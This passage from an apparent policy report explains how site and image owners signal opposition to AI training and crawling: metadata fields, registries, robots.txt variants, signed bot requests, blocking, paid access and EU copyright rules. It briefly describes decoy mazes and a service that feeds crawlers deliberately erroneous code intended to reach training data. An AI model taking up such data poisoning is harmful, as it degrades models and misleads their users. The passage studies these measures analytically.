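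Book publishers have adopted TDMRep more visibly than newspapers. According to W3C's *TDMRep Adopters*, Hachette Livre uses it on most of its publishing houses' websites, and Penguin Random House Spain puts it in e-books. Among news publishers, IPTC found the tdmrep.json file at 6 of 502, including IPTC itself, and the TDMRep tag in page code at 9 of 547, including Corriere della Sera and the Frankfurter Allgemeine. Only the Chicago Tribune appears on both lists, so a crawler that looked only for the file would miss eight of the fourteen sites.

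The art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced two simpler tags in 2022. `noai` is a request that AI developers not use a page's content, and `noimageai` limits the request to images. No standards body has adopted either. A server can send the tags in a header with the image itself, but they are usually in the code of the page around it. IPTC found them at only one of 502 news publishers, Japan's Livedoor News, but this is weak evidence about their use on artists' sites, where they began.

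A third format, Spawning's ai.txt, is a file placed beside robots.txt. ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt* explains that it lets a site state permission for AI training separately for each file type. Keller reports that Spawning apparently ceased operating in summer 2025 and that ai.txt ended with it. Any ai.txt files still on servers use a format that nobody maintains.

### Fields inside the image

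Image files have long carried hidden text fields for the photographer's name, the caption and the copyright notice. In October 2023 IPTC added a field called Data Mining. IPTC (2023) lists nine possible values, including "allowed", "prohibited for AI/ML training" and "prohibited except for search engine indexing". An empty field doesn't count as permission. Photographers can choose a value from a menu in Photo Mechanic, a program that press photographers use to caption pictures.

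In IPTC's monthly survey, 14 of 547 publishers had at least one image with the field filled in, for a total of 47 images. The count includes images with any value in the field, so some may allow mining.

The field is easily lost. IPTC's *About Metawatch* reports that 89.3% of the news images its survey sampled in September 2026 had no embedded metadata. Publishers' systems remove it, as do the delivery services that resize pictures for different screens. Some images may never have had any, and the survey can't distinguish these cases because it covers only published pages. It also samples only the main photograph of each article, which is the one most likely to have come from an agency with its credit intact, so smaller pictures are probably less likely to have metadata.

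Publishers can fix missing image metadata. A 2019 survey found credit information on none of USA Today's images, and IPTC now finds it on 95%. The Washington Post's share fell from 31% to zero. Across four runs in 2026, nine publishers that had no metadata gained some, while eighteen lost all of theirs.

A more elaborate method uses Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains it. Early versions of the format let an owner mark four uses (data mining, AI training, generative AI training and inference) as allowed, not allowed or constrained. Rosenthol (2024), an engineer at Adobe, told the TDMRep group in March 2024 that a separate body had taken over this statement of permitted uses. In *Writing assertions and actions*, the Content Authenticity Initiative now tells developers to use that body's version,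 whose label begins with "cawg" instead of "c2pa".

The move has confused regulators. When a European consultation listed "C2PA TDM Assertions" among the opt-out methods, C2PA (2026) clarified that its specification contains none. IPTC found the replacement at only one of 502 publishers, which was IPTC itself. Only 0.54% of the images in the November run of IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) had any C2PA data, so few could have carried the replacement.

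### Fingerprints and registries

*TDM-AI* (Posth and Richly, 2024) proposes an opt-out that doesn't have to be attached to the file. The protocol, also written TDM·AI, uses the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a fingerprint that software calculates from the content. A photographer's software, for example, computes the code, signs a declaration about AI training and publishes both in a registry. An AI company that finds a copy anywhere can compute the code again and use it to look up the declaration.

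The fingerprint can survive a change of format, compression, cropping and small edits, according to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, an article about a feasibility study for the European Commission. The study examined such a registry as an addition to other methods, and the Commission has not yet decided whether to build one. A registry would also let photographers change their choice for every copy by editing one entry, whereas a field inside a file keeps its old value in copies already made.

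An edited copy of an image may produce a similar but not identical code, so the software needs a rule for how similar two codes must be to count as a match. A rule that is too strict misses a heavily cropped photo of a jar of honey, and one that is too loose may apply one photographer's opt-out to another's photo of the same jar.

Posth argues that an opt-out declaration should identify the person making it and that this person needs legal authority over the work. A signature can establish who made the declaration, but not whether they had that authority. Either the photographer or the newspaper could sign a declaration about the honey show picture, and the registry would need a way to settle a dispute between them.

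Registries also depend on whoever runs them. Spawning's Do Not Train registry disappeared along with ai.txt. In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) published every legal opt-out request it had received, partly because many users of its archive didn't know about the requests. It has since marked that post obsolete.

### The honey show photograph on its travels

Suppose an unusually thorough member has opted out in several ways, and the association's site has a robots.txt rule and a `noai` tag. The picture file has a Data Mining value and a C2PA record, the member has registered its fingerprint, and "© J. Marsh, no AI use" is written across a corner of the picture. The table shows which of these refusals someone who finds a copy can detect.

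| Refusal | The newspaper reuses the original file | The newspaper's software resizes it and strips metadata | A reader posts a cropped screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule or tdmrep.json | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| `noai` tag in the page | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Data Mining field or C2PA record | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Words across the corner | Survive | Survive, if still legible | Lost if the crop removes them |
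| Registered fingerprint | Survives | Usually survives | May survive, depending on the crop |

A developer can miss an opt-out tag in a web page's code even if nobody has reposted the image. Many image datasets list each image's address and caption but omit the address of the page where it appeared, so a developer who downloads images from the list never sees that page's code.

### What owners had written on the images in CommonPool

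CommonPool, drawn from Common Crawl, is such a list, with 12.8 billion entries. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (November 2025), Chung Peng Lee and colleagues searched two subsets of it for any sign of what owners wanted. They kept only entries with English captions and working links, which left 4.8 million images in the smaller subset and 47.7 million in the larger.

The researchers looked for copyright notices in three places: the caption, the words visible in the image, and the copyright field in the metadata that cameras and editing software write. In the smaller subset they found these:

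| Where the notice was | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Words in the image | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| Any of the three | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The first three rows add up to only 747 more than the last row, so hardly any image had a notice in two places. A developer who checked only captions would have missed more than nine in ten of the images with notices. The shares were almost the same in the larger subset, and the researchers used them to estimate that about 122 million English-captioned entries in the whole collection carry copyright information.

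That isn't a count of refusals, because the search also matched all six Creative Commons licences, which let the public reuse work on certain conditions. A plain "© 2014" is only a claim of ownership, and its author had probably never thought about AI.

Terms of service gave stronger evidence of refusal, but the terms were often those of the company hosting the image, not the photographer's. Of the images from the 50 most common domains, about 60% came from domains whose terms forbid scraping, and only 3.2% from domains whose terms also ruled out AI unconditionally. More than a quarter of these images were on content delivery networks such as Amazon's, and almost a fifth were on website hosting services. Amazon's terms don't show what a photographer agreed to on the page where the picture appeared, and the dataset doesn't include that page.

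Robots.txt files on the same domains were clearer. Those that named GPTBot covered 578,498 images and blocked it completely for 93.1% of them. But the usual tool for downloading CommonPool's images doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or any other AI crawler, so those rules don't stop the download.

### How well software spots a watermark

Watermarks were far more common than written notices. The researchers checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106 of them, or about 11%. They then gave the same images to four detectors. Two were image models that someone had trained specifically on watermarks, and two were general models that can read images and answer in words. Working back from the published error rates gives these counts:

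| Detector | Watermarks found, out of 106 | False alarms, out of 849 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, trained on watermarks | 55 | 74 |
| MobileViTv2, trained on watermarks | 79 | 638 |
| RolmOCR, general | 63 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 12B, general | 78 | 112 |

No watermark appeared in 88.9% of these images, so a program that never reported one would have been more accurate overall than three of the four detectors. Yet YOLOv8 had found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test collection, with few false alarms. The detectors did badly on ordinary web images largely because they mistook other text, such as shop signs or slogans, for watermarks.

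LAION-5B, an older dataset that overlaps with CommonPool, includes a watermark score for every image. A developer could use the score to exclude watermarked images, but at the usual cutoff it missed about half of them, and two-thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark.

The two general models still offered the best balance between finding watermarks and avoiding false alarms, although nobody had trained them for this task. Both are small by current standards, and newer models should do better, since the main difficulty is telling a watermark from other writing. Language models can also sort the results, such as by distinguishing a Creative Commons licence from "no AI use". Pattern matching would need a separate rule for every wording to do this. Lawenda's scan of legal pages relied on the same ability of language models.

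Software can therefore now detect some informal refusals. If a developer's software can describe the jar of honey in a photograph, it can probably read the sentence printed beside the jar. Developers who ignore such sentences can't easily claim that only a person could have read them, but they may still object to losing usable images. Leaving out everything Gemma flagged would have removed 74% of the watermarked images and 13% of the clean ones. A company with billions of pictures might accept that loss, but a small research group might not.

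Being able to read a watermark doesn't settle whether its owner objects to training, however. The watermark may belong to a stock agency that sells training licences, a photographer who wants only credit, or a website that stamped its name on somebody else's work. A developer could treat every watermark as a refusal, which respects the owners who object and does little harm to those who don't. It could instead guess each owner's wishes, which keeps more data, but the developer benefits when it wrongly assumes consent.

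### Refusals with conditions

Owners don't always want to refuse outright. Cloudflare's Content Signals, announced in September 2025, divide use into three kinds: `search`, `ai-input` (grounding, for example) and `ai-train`. A site that welcomes search engines but not training adds a line to robots.txt:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Cloudflare's vocabulary covers grounding, on which the IETF's AIPREF group has not agreed. Cloudflare controls the vocabulary but has released the text for anyone to use and offered it to the group.

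IPTC found Content Signals at 21 of 502 news publishers, in countries including Norway and Uzbekistan. All 21 allowed search and refused training, and 17 left grounding blank. Those 17 seem to have used a template rather than made separate decisions, since their choices are identical. Of the other four, The Atlantic and Norway's Dagbladet refused grounding, while the Swedish broadcaster SVT and the Dutch newspaper Nederlands Dagblad allowed it.

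Nederlands Dagblad also puts the TDMRep tag on its articles, which reserves all text and data mining. A crawler operator who checks only that tag would conclude that they need permission, while one who checks only robots.txt would conclude that they may use the articles in AI answers. The two signals can be reconciled by reading the tag as reserving the newspaper's rights and robots.txt as permitting some uses, but neither format specifies that reading.

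Really Simple Licensing (RSL) adds licence terms, set out in a file that a line in robots.txt or a header points to. The file can permit or refuse the same three uses and several broader ones. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains that "ai-all" covers training, input and inclusion in an AI system's index, while "all" covers every kind of automated processing. According to the RSL Collective, the owner can offer the content free, ask for credit, or charge for each crawl or each answer that uses it. The beekeepers might ask only for credit. A charge per answer would be harder for them to enforce, because only the AI company knows how often its model has used the page.

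Keller writes that RSL's first version, in July 2025, took its categories of use from the IETF draft, but that by September it had switched to Cloudflare's terms. Keller objects that RSL treats access to public pages as something to buy, includes almost nothing about uses that copyright law allows without permission, and favours those with the staff to manage licences. The difference between holding content and owning it also matters more once there is a price, because a newspaper could use RSL to charge for the honey show photograph even though it belongs to a member of the association.

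These objections apply less to an owner who uses RSL to offer work freely with credit. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the licences, supports the format.

When the RSL Collective (2025) announced version 1.0 of the RSL standard, it said the standard's supporters represented most of the high-quality US web pages that AI platforms use. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports an RSL licence in robots.txt for only two of about 500 publishers worldwide. Both could be true, because IPTC's sample includes few American publishers and an organisation can support a standard without implementing it.

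Creative Commons has also worked on conditions of its own, called CC signals. *Preference Signals for AI Data Use* gives examples that attach an exception to an AIPREF statement:

```
Content-Usage: ai-use=n;exceptions=cc-cr
```

One example line refuses AI use unless the user gives credit. Another refuses generative training unless the developer gives credit and meets a condition called "Ecosystem". The examples use the labels `ai-use` and `train-genai`. AIPREF's August 2026 draft includes neither label, so software that follows the draft would find no training preference in either example.

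Credit is a reasonable condition for grounding, where an assistant can link to the page it used. That condition is much harder to meet in training, because the model's output has no single source to link to. A developer could publish the names of everyone whose work it trained on, but J. Marsh would get little recognition from being one of millions.

### Published formats and known readers

All these adoption figures count publishers who send a signal, and don't show that any AI developer acts on it. For comparison, the same IPTC survey found that about half of news publishers used robots.txt to refuse one or more of the bots it tracks. The main AI developers have at least promised to read robots.txt.

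Among tags in page code, companies have made the clearest commitments on `nosnippet` and `noarchive`, both decades older than the AI boom. Google documents that `nosnippet`, which stops a search engine from quoting a page, also applies to its AI Overviews and AI Mode. Microsoft is retiring `noarchive` as an AI control. IPTC counts both tags separately from dedicated AI opt-outs because many publishers set them for other reasons.

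The main argument for TDMRep is legal. The W3C group contends that AI companies can't ignore the protocol under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Picture agencies have made a similar case for the Data Mining field. Their association, CEPIC (2026), took part in a European Commission workshop on opt-out protocols in June and urged the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata. These arguments concern which signals developers ought to read, and the Commission's choice of protocols could make reading some of them mandatory.

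Even if a developer promised to honour every format, it would be hard to check that it did. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) describes a tool that lists each crawler that has requested a forbidden path, the rule it broke and the number of violations. The tool checks whether a site has Content Signals, but not whether crawlers follow them.

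## Blocking, bot identification and paid access

The beekeepers' robots.txt file works only if GPTBot obeys it. Their server could instead refuse to send GPTBot any pages, usually by replying with the status code 403 ("forbidden"). This also stops crawlers that never read robots.txt, if the server can recognise them.

### How a server recognises a bot

The quickest check is the user agent. One line in the server's settings can refuse every request that contains the name "GPTBot", but a similar line is not a safe way to admit Googlebot, because other bots can fake the name.

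Network addresses are harder to fake, and large operators publish the ranges their bots use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that this suits large companies better than small ones, because a small company usually rents machines from a cloud provider, which owns the addresses. A published list therefore proves little about who is using them. The company could buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

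Neither check catches a program that calls itself a browser. To detect one, a site can score visitors' behaviour, as the newer CAPTCHAs do. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes Cloudflare's score as a combination of known technical fingerprints, JavaScript checks and machine learning. A determined scraper can still get past all these checks by behaving enough like an ordinary visitor.

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray measured how much a site's response depends on the name a client gives (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under different names, changing nothing else, and counted the sites that served requests made as Chrome but refused those made under another name.

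| Name in the request | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| python-requests, a common scripting tool | 23.1% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% |

The researchers had sent their own requests under the AI companies' names, so many of these sites may have been blocking only impostors. To check, they had Anthropic's real fetcher try to open 180 pages that had been blocked when they sent requests labelled Claude-User. The fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages and did not open another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Sites blocked it from only 2%. The test covered one company's fetcher and no training crawlers, which sites block more often.

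A site's robots.txt file is a poor guide to whether its server will refuse an AI fetcher. Sites whose robots.txt didn't disallow the fetcher accounted for 88% of refusals, and 62% of the sites that did disallow a fetcher served it anyway.

### Signed requests, step by step

Web Bot Auth is an IETF working group, and also the usual name for the method it is developing, which lets a bot identify itself without owning any addresses. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Suppose a small company runs an assistant called HiveHelper. Under their draft, a visit to the beekeepers' site would go like this:

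1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a file at a standard location on its own domain.
2. When a neighbour asks about swarms, HiveHelper prepares a request for the beekeepers' page and signs parts of it. The signature has to cover at least the site's name or the page's full address, and it includes the times at which it was made and will expire.
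3. HiveHelper sends the request with three extra headers. One contains the signature, another lists what it covers and which key made it, and the last gives the location of the public key.
4. The beekeepers' server looks for a stored copy of that key. If it has none, it fetches the key file over an encrypted connection.
5. The server checks the signature and its expiry time, then applies whatever rule the nephew has set for HiveHelper.

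In step 4 the server has to look up the key and its location together. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key on its own domain, wait for the server to store it, and then sign requests with that key while naming HiveHelper's location. The signatures would pass because the server would use the stored key without ever opening HiveHelper's key file, and the nephew would blame HiveHelper for the requests.

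A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at HiveHelper's location signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove who runs HiveHelper, whether the assistant is harmless, or whether the neighbour authorised the visit. Meunier and Major's protocol doesn't cover delegation or the authentication of human users. A company with a bad record can also abandon its domain and start again under a new one.

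The signature may not even prove that HiveHelper sent this particular request. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on the site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. If the signature also covers the path, an intercepted copy works for only one page.

Signatures would still help site owners who read their logs. If GPTBot signed its requests, a signed visit to a page closed to it would be strong evidence against OpenAI, whereas anyone could send an unsigned request under the same name. Unsigned requests are the norm, however, and the draft says that a verifier that sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender."

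The working group has adopted the draft but has not yet published it as a standard. The current version is dated 1 September 2026. *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal website, reports that the group was due to submit its standards for approval by 30 April. The guide also lists early adopters: OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent, and Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and Vercel can verify signatures.

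### Blocking by default

Few site owners write rules of this kind themselves. A content delivery network, which sits between a site and its visitors, can apply them for thousands of customers at once. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that Cloudflare serves nearly 20% of the internet, so its default settings affect many sites.

Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* explains that on 15 September 2026, new domains got defaults that allow search crawlers but block training crawlers and agents on pages that show advertisements. Search Engine Journal adds that existing customers on the free plan would get the same settings unless they had already made a choice. If the beekeepers joined now, the defaults wouldn't keep GPTBot out, because their site has no advertisements.

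Chen and colleagues found signs of such rules in which bots sites refused. Among popular sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused an unknown bot. The rates for both bots were higher behind Akamai, another large network, at 45% and 32%. Among less popular sites behind Cloudflare, 25% refused GPTBot and 9% refused ChatGPT-User. The September defaults treat training crawlers and agents alike, so this gap more likely comes from older settings.

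In July, Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* that unless customers opted out before the deadline, blocking training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, which crawl for both search and training. A site owner who wanted to stay out of AI models could therefore disappear from search. PPC Land reports that on 21 August Cloudflare changed its "Disallow" option so that it writes a no-training preference into robots.txt and lets cooperating search crawlers continue.

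The "Block" and "Disallow AI Training" options are easy to confuse. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, warned in October that "Block" still shuts out all three search crawlers and recommended "Disallow AI Training" to customers who want to remain in search. Choosing "Block" by mistake can also shut out Brave, the search engine Claude uses, because a site that blocks Googlebot also blocks Brave.

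### Charging for pages

A server can also reply with the status code 402, "Payment Required". In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial called pay per crawl, in which a publisher sets one price per request for the whole site and chooses whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. A crawler that is charged receives the page if its request includes an agreement to pay, and otherwise receives a 402 reply with the price. Cloudflare acts as the merchant and collects the money for the publisher.

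At a tenth of a cent per page, a crawler that fetched all 60 pages of the beekeepers' site every week would owe them about $3 a year. A large news archive could earn much more, but only if crawlers accept the price. Godberry Studios, a weak source, relays a report from Stack Overflow that some bots stopped requesting pages after a 402 (Payment Required) reply. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 3.9% of the refusals sent to crawlers using AI names were 402 replies and 82% were 403 (Forbidden), so most sites that refused them were not offering a price.

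A year after the trial began, Cloudflare announced a move to "pay per use", which PPC Land describes as tying payments to citations. This fits grounding better, since a page that an assistant never cites may have been of little value to it. But a publisher's server can't count citations, because it sees only requests.

### Making visitors do a calculation

A proof-of-work page makes each visitor's computer solve a small problem before it can load the site. The idea came from efforts to make spam take more computing power to send. Anubis, a free program popular with sites that host software projects, sends the browser a string of characters. The browser adds a number to the string, runs the result through a standard function called SHA-256, and tries new numbers until the output begins with four zeros. Each of those digits has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average.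 The server checks the answer with a single attempt and issues a pass that lasts a week.

Ormandy, in *Anubis*, measured about two million attempts a second on a free cloud machine. At that speed, one reader can get a week's pass to a site in about 0.03 seconds. A crawler that can reuse its passes needs only 10,000 of them to fetch ten million pages spread over 10,000 sites, which takes about five minutes of computing.

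In the worst case, the crawler has to earn a new pass for every page. The table shows what that would cost, assuming a round rental price of one cent per machine-hour.

| Zeros required | One reader, one pass | Crawler, ten million passes | Crawler's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the default) | 0.03 seconds | 87 hours | $0.87 |
| 5 | 0.5 seconds | 1,389 hours | $14 |
| 6 | 8 seconds | 22,222 hours | $222 |

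Even at a difficulty of six zeros, the crawler pays about two thousandths of a cent per page. A reader whose phone is ten times slower than the cloud machine would wait 80 seconds. Ormandy concludes that proof of work mainly penalises people with weak devices, and these numbers make that hard to dispute.

A site operator who posts as Symbiote described more than a million requests from over 500,000 addresses. In the same discussion, a defender of proof of work correctly pointed out that a scraper like this would need a pass for each address, but 500,000 default passes take only about 4.3 hours of computing, or four cents' worth.

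Anubis helps more by stopping crude scrapers and making others easier to identify than by using up their computing power. Many scrapers are simple programs that can't do the calculation until somebody rewrites them. A scraper that avoids the work by keeping a single address or giving its real name becomes easy to slow down or refuse. The puzzle can also protect a weak server from overload, since the server does no demanding work until it receives an answer. According to Fayolle, Anubis's own documentation describes proof of work as a supplement to stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

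### Decoy pages

Some site owners prefer to waste a crawler's time. A program such as Iocaine sends suspected crawlers an endless maze of generated pages, each with links to more. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a simple crawler on an Iocaine maze and on an ordinary site of similar design. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler's operator can avoid most of this waste by limiting how many pages the crawler takes from one site.

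Other decoys target the model instead of the crawler. Poison Fountain, a service that site owners can connect to their servers, produces plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 68% of a sample. They also ran the service's code through the filters used for a public training collection, which check form rather than accuracy, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code.

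Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different decoy documents from three sites. The FineWeb training dataset also contains one page from an earlier crawl of another maze program, Nepenthes. These are tiny amounts, and the study didn't test whether they affected any model.

It makes little sense to punish Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt and whose archive researchers use for many purposes besides AI. Nepenthes leaves its maze open to crawlers by default. An operator who first disallows the maze in robots.txt has a much better justification for trapping crawlers, because only those that ignore robots.txt will enter.

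### Reddit's move towards logins

Requiring a login gives a site an account it can limit or close, instead of only guesses about the visitor. On 29 October 2026 Reddit announced that it would become a mainly logged-in service. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that tests will begin outside the United States in the fourth quarter. Logged-out visitors will still be able to see the homepage and pages they reach from a search engine or a shared link. Reddit hasn't decided what else they may see. Users won't have to give their real names.

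Reddit had been restricting access in stages. In July it began to require a login for its older interface. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Require You To Log In To Use Old Reddit* quotes an employee who called the logged-out version "a significant source of abusive scraping". Reddit also says most unauthorised scraping takes place outside the logged-in service.

Scraping is only one of Reddit's reasons for requiring a login, though. Chief executive Steve Huffman told Axios that people who log in stay longer and that Reddit can target advertisements to them better. Advertising brought in $847 million in the third quarter, while all other revenue, including data licences, came to $48 million.

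Ending logged-out browsing on Reddit will also affect far more people than scrapers. Nearly 59% of Reddit's daily users were logged out in the third quarter (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*). Huffman considers the financial risk small because over 80% of the company's income comes from its app and logged-in users. A small site that depends on strangers doesn't have that protection. If the beekeepers required an account, the neighbour with a swarm in the chimney would probably ring someone else. A login also doesn't stop a browser agent working inside a user's own account.

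### Effects on traffic and income

Blocking AI crawlers by name removes less traffic than many site owners might expect. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare's figures for December 2025, in which people made 47% of requests for web pages and bots other than AI crawlers made 44%. That leaves about 9% for AI crawlers, not counting any that Cloudflare mistook for people or other bots.

*Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking* also reports that traffic from ByteDance's Bytespider fell by 71% in a year after Cloudflare introduced one-click blocking. This is Cloudflare's figure for its own product, with no comparison group, and ByteDance may have reduced its crawling for other reasons.

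*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* provides a better, independent measurement of the effect on visitors. It found that large publishers lost about 7% of weekly visits in the six weeks after they disallowed AI crawlers. A panel of human browsers showed a similar drop, which suggests that the missing visitors weren't just bots, but the margin of error for that estimate includes no effect. The overall loss was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

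These publishers used robots.txt, and the main results end in May 2024, before Google added AI Overviews to its search results. A server block in 2026 could reduce a publisher's traffic more, because more people now find pages through assistants, or less, if assistants answer so fully that few users click through.

The clearest income figures come from negotiated licences. Reddit has licensing agreements with OpenAI and Google, and the Google agreement is reportedly worth $60 million a year. Reddit's non-advertising revenue rose 35% from a year earlier to $48 million, but the company doesn't separate the licences from its other sales. Blocking companies without a licence makes such licences more valuable, so a large site has a reason to block even when crawlers cause it little trouble.

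### Who else gets shut out

In August 2025 Reddit said it had caught AI companies copying its data from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, and limited the archive to Reddit's homepage. Willison (2025), in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*, regretted that the Wayback Machine can no longer save posts, comments or profiles. Reddit had a real problem to fix, since a block on its own server does little if anyone can copy the same pages from an archive. But future historians will have a list of popular headlines without the conversations under them.

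Researchers have a similar problem. In tests by Chen and colleagues, about a quarter of popular sites refused requests identified as Common Crawl, and nearly as many refused the scripting tool that students often use to collect pages. When the same program was identified as Chrome instead of an AI crawler, 61% of the refusals disappeared. Operators who identify their crawlers honestly therefore lose access to some sites, and those who can't prove who they are lose the most access.

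Blocking also harms the users of small assistants. When Chen and colleagues gave six language models a block page instead of the real page, the models' answers changed in ways that mattered to the user for nearly every page.

Small search engines face the same obstacle. In 2024, 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that Bing, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek had stopped returning full Reddit results after Google's deal. Google also benefits from using one crawler for both search and AI, because few sites will risk blocking it. Willison calls this deeply unfair to rival developers and wonders whether Cloudflare has enough influence to make Google reconsider. Google-Extended partly addresses this complaint, but only for sites that trust Google to honour it. Cloudflare's supporters can reasonably argue that only a company of its size could pressure Google over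 this.

Cloudflare's size is also a worry, because a crawler it misclassifies may lose access to thousands of sites whose owners have never heard of that crawler. Cloudflare and Akamai handle 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested but account for 75% of the refusals. Cloudflare decides each bot's category, sets the defaults, verifies signatures and collects payments, and one of its employees is writing the standard for those signatures.

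Defenders reply that customers can change the settings, and that a volunteer with a small server has no other practical way to tell one bot from another. They can also point to Web Bot Auth, which gives a small crawler a verifiable identity for little more than the cost of a domain name. Any server can check a signature without asking Cloudflare or joining a central register. This last argument holds only if networks judge newcomers by their behaviour, because a network could still admit only a few well-known signers.

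Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, supports site owners' right to set conditions on access but calls for public-interest and privacy safeguards in any bot identification system. Signed requests raise a privacy concern for a lone researcher because they tie every visit to a public identity. The draft advises against keys that represent a particular person, so a student would do better to sign as a university project than under their own name.

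## When copyright and competition law give a signal force

The beekeepers' terms of use forbid using their text for artificial intelligence, but a crawler can collect the whole site without opening the page that contains those terms. In the European Union, a valid refusal removes the legal permission that AI developers usually rely on. US law gives a published refusal much less weight. European competition regulators have begun to examine whether website owners can refuse in practice.

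### How a refusal becomes a legal condition

Copyright owners control who may copy their work, and a company that downloads a photograph for a training set makes a copy. It therefore needs the owner's permission or a legal exception. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive provides an exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right to such uses in an appropriate manner, which for content on the public web means in machine-readable form.

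Suppose a company copies the honey show photograph to train an image model. If J. Marsh, who took it, hasn't made a reservation, the company can rely on the exception and owes nothing. If Marsh has made a valid reservation, the company has to buy a licence, find another exception or leave the picture out. The reservation removes the company's defence but gives Marsh no new right, so it has no effect on material that copyright doesn't protect, such as the dates in the swarm rota.

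Article 3 of the directive has a separate exception for scientific research organisations, and owners can't opt out of that one. A university with lawful access to the photograph could mine it regardless of what Marsh had written on it.

To sue under these rules, an owner has to know that a company copied a particular work, which outsiders can rarely see. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover finding and respecting reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including through state-of-the-art technologies. According to one of the Act's recitals, this applies to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained. A regulator can therefore object to how a developer looks for refusals without first proving that the developer copied a particular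 work.

The general-purpose AI code of practice turns this duty into more specific commitments for companies that sign it. Under Measure 1.3, signatories promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols that a standards organisation has adopted, or that are workable, widely used and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey Article 53.

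This gives robots.txt more legal weight than its own standard does. Under that standard, the rules are not access authorisation, but a signatory that ignores them breaks a commitment. If the IETF adopts its AIPREF vocabulary as a standard, signatories would have to respect that too, without a separate EU agreement. Kelley's shared training token has no such standing yet, but a company that has promised to read the token would struggle to argue in court that its software can't read it.

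### Two answers on plain language

A sentence in a site's terms is a harder case because its author wrote it for people. German courts have disagreed about whether such a sentence can be machine-readable. Both rulings came in stock photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, the nonprofit behind the LAION-5B image dataset.

CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) gives an English version of the Federal Court of Justice's summary of the facts. In the second half of 2021, LAION took image addresses from an existing American dataset and downloaded the pictures. It used software to check whether each picture matched its description, then published 5.85 billion pairs of addresses and descriptions for those that did, without the pictures. One of the pictures it downloaded was a preview of a Kneschke photograph from a picture agency's website.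 The agency's terms, which CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reproduces, included an instruction not to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It considered LAION a research organisation, so no refusal could have helped him. But the judges also commented on the general exception. According to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, they thought an ordinary sentence could be machine-readable because crawlers can use AI to process it. They reasoned that the duty in Article 53(1)(c) to use state-of-the-art technology includes software that can analyse natural language. Recital 18 of the directive supports this reading by listing a website's terms and conditions among machine-readable means. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency,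 notes that the court didn't need these remarks to reach its result.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). It agreed that LAION was doing research, and held that the general exception also applied because the agency's refusal wasn't machine-readable. Keller, writing for Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, describes the court's standard as "machine-actionable", meaning that software has to be able to interpret a refusal well enough to leave the content out automatically.

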